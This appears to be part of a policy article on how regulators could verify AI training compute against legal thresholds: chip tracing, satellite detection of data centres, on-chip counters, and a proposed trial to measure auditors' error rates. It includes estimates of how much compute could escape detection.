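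Chip counts are more useful for finding developers that have reported nothing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total. The search for facilities covered only large sites, and many of the other owners could probably be traced. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for. These chips are unlikely to be in one place, but a million H100s working together could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days.

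Satellite images can show where large data centres are, mainly because of their cooling equipment. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about ten months to perform 10^26 FLOP but only one month for 10^25, so satellite search suits the American threshold better than the European one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail if thresholds drop, and that even larger sites might escape notice if their owners tried to hide them.

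### Counters inside the chips

The most direct measurement would come from the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but they exist for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. Ansari considers them good enough for regulators who deal with cooperative companies. For cases with less trust, engineers have proposed a separate processor in a sealed case that would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip, or thousands of tiny security circuits spread across the chip.

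No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have one. If chipmakers had started when he published his survey in April 2026, meters would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

Some chips can already sign a statement about the work they have done without revealing the code or data. They use a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, but when Ansari wrote, the trusted execution environments on AI chips could not cover a job that ran on several chips at once.

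Even if a counter recorded operations reliably, someone would still have to decide which ones belonged to which model and whether the law includes them.

### What a trial would have to demonstrate

A trial of compute auditing would have to measure how often auditors are wrong. A developer could train several models while a referee records the true totals. The referee would then alter some of the developer's records before the auditors receive them. The auditors would report a total for each model and say which records they distrusted. The results should include the alterations they missed and the unaltered records they rejected. Auditors could check compliance with the EU's 30 per cent margin only if the error in their own totals were considerably smaller.

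*OPEN-1B* would be a good place to start because anyone can recompute its training. The trial would then have to move to a run on thousands of chips of different kinds, with long stretches of reinforcement learning and synthetic data from other models. To test coverage, the referee could remove one of these jobs from the log and see whether the auditors noticed the unlogged chip-hours in the cloud company's records.

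The compute needed for verification has to stay reasonable at that scale. The times in *ReplayAudit* might suggest that a verifier needs 40 per cent of the compute used in training. At that share, checking a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more compute than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Random sampling should reduce the share, but the trial would have to show that it does, and that auditors can work without taking the model or its data off the developer's premises.

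Ruling out undeclared runs is the most demanding test, because auditors would have to account for nearly all of a company's chip time. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If auditors could not explain 1 per cent of that, the company could have hidden a training run above the EU's threshold. Dean and Larsen claim that an audit of how a company divides its chips can achieve an error of 6 per cent of total compute, which would be enough to hide a run of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.
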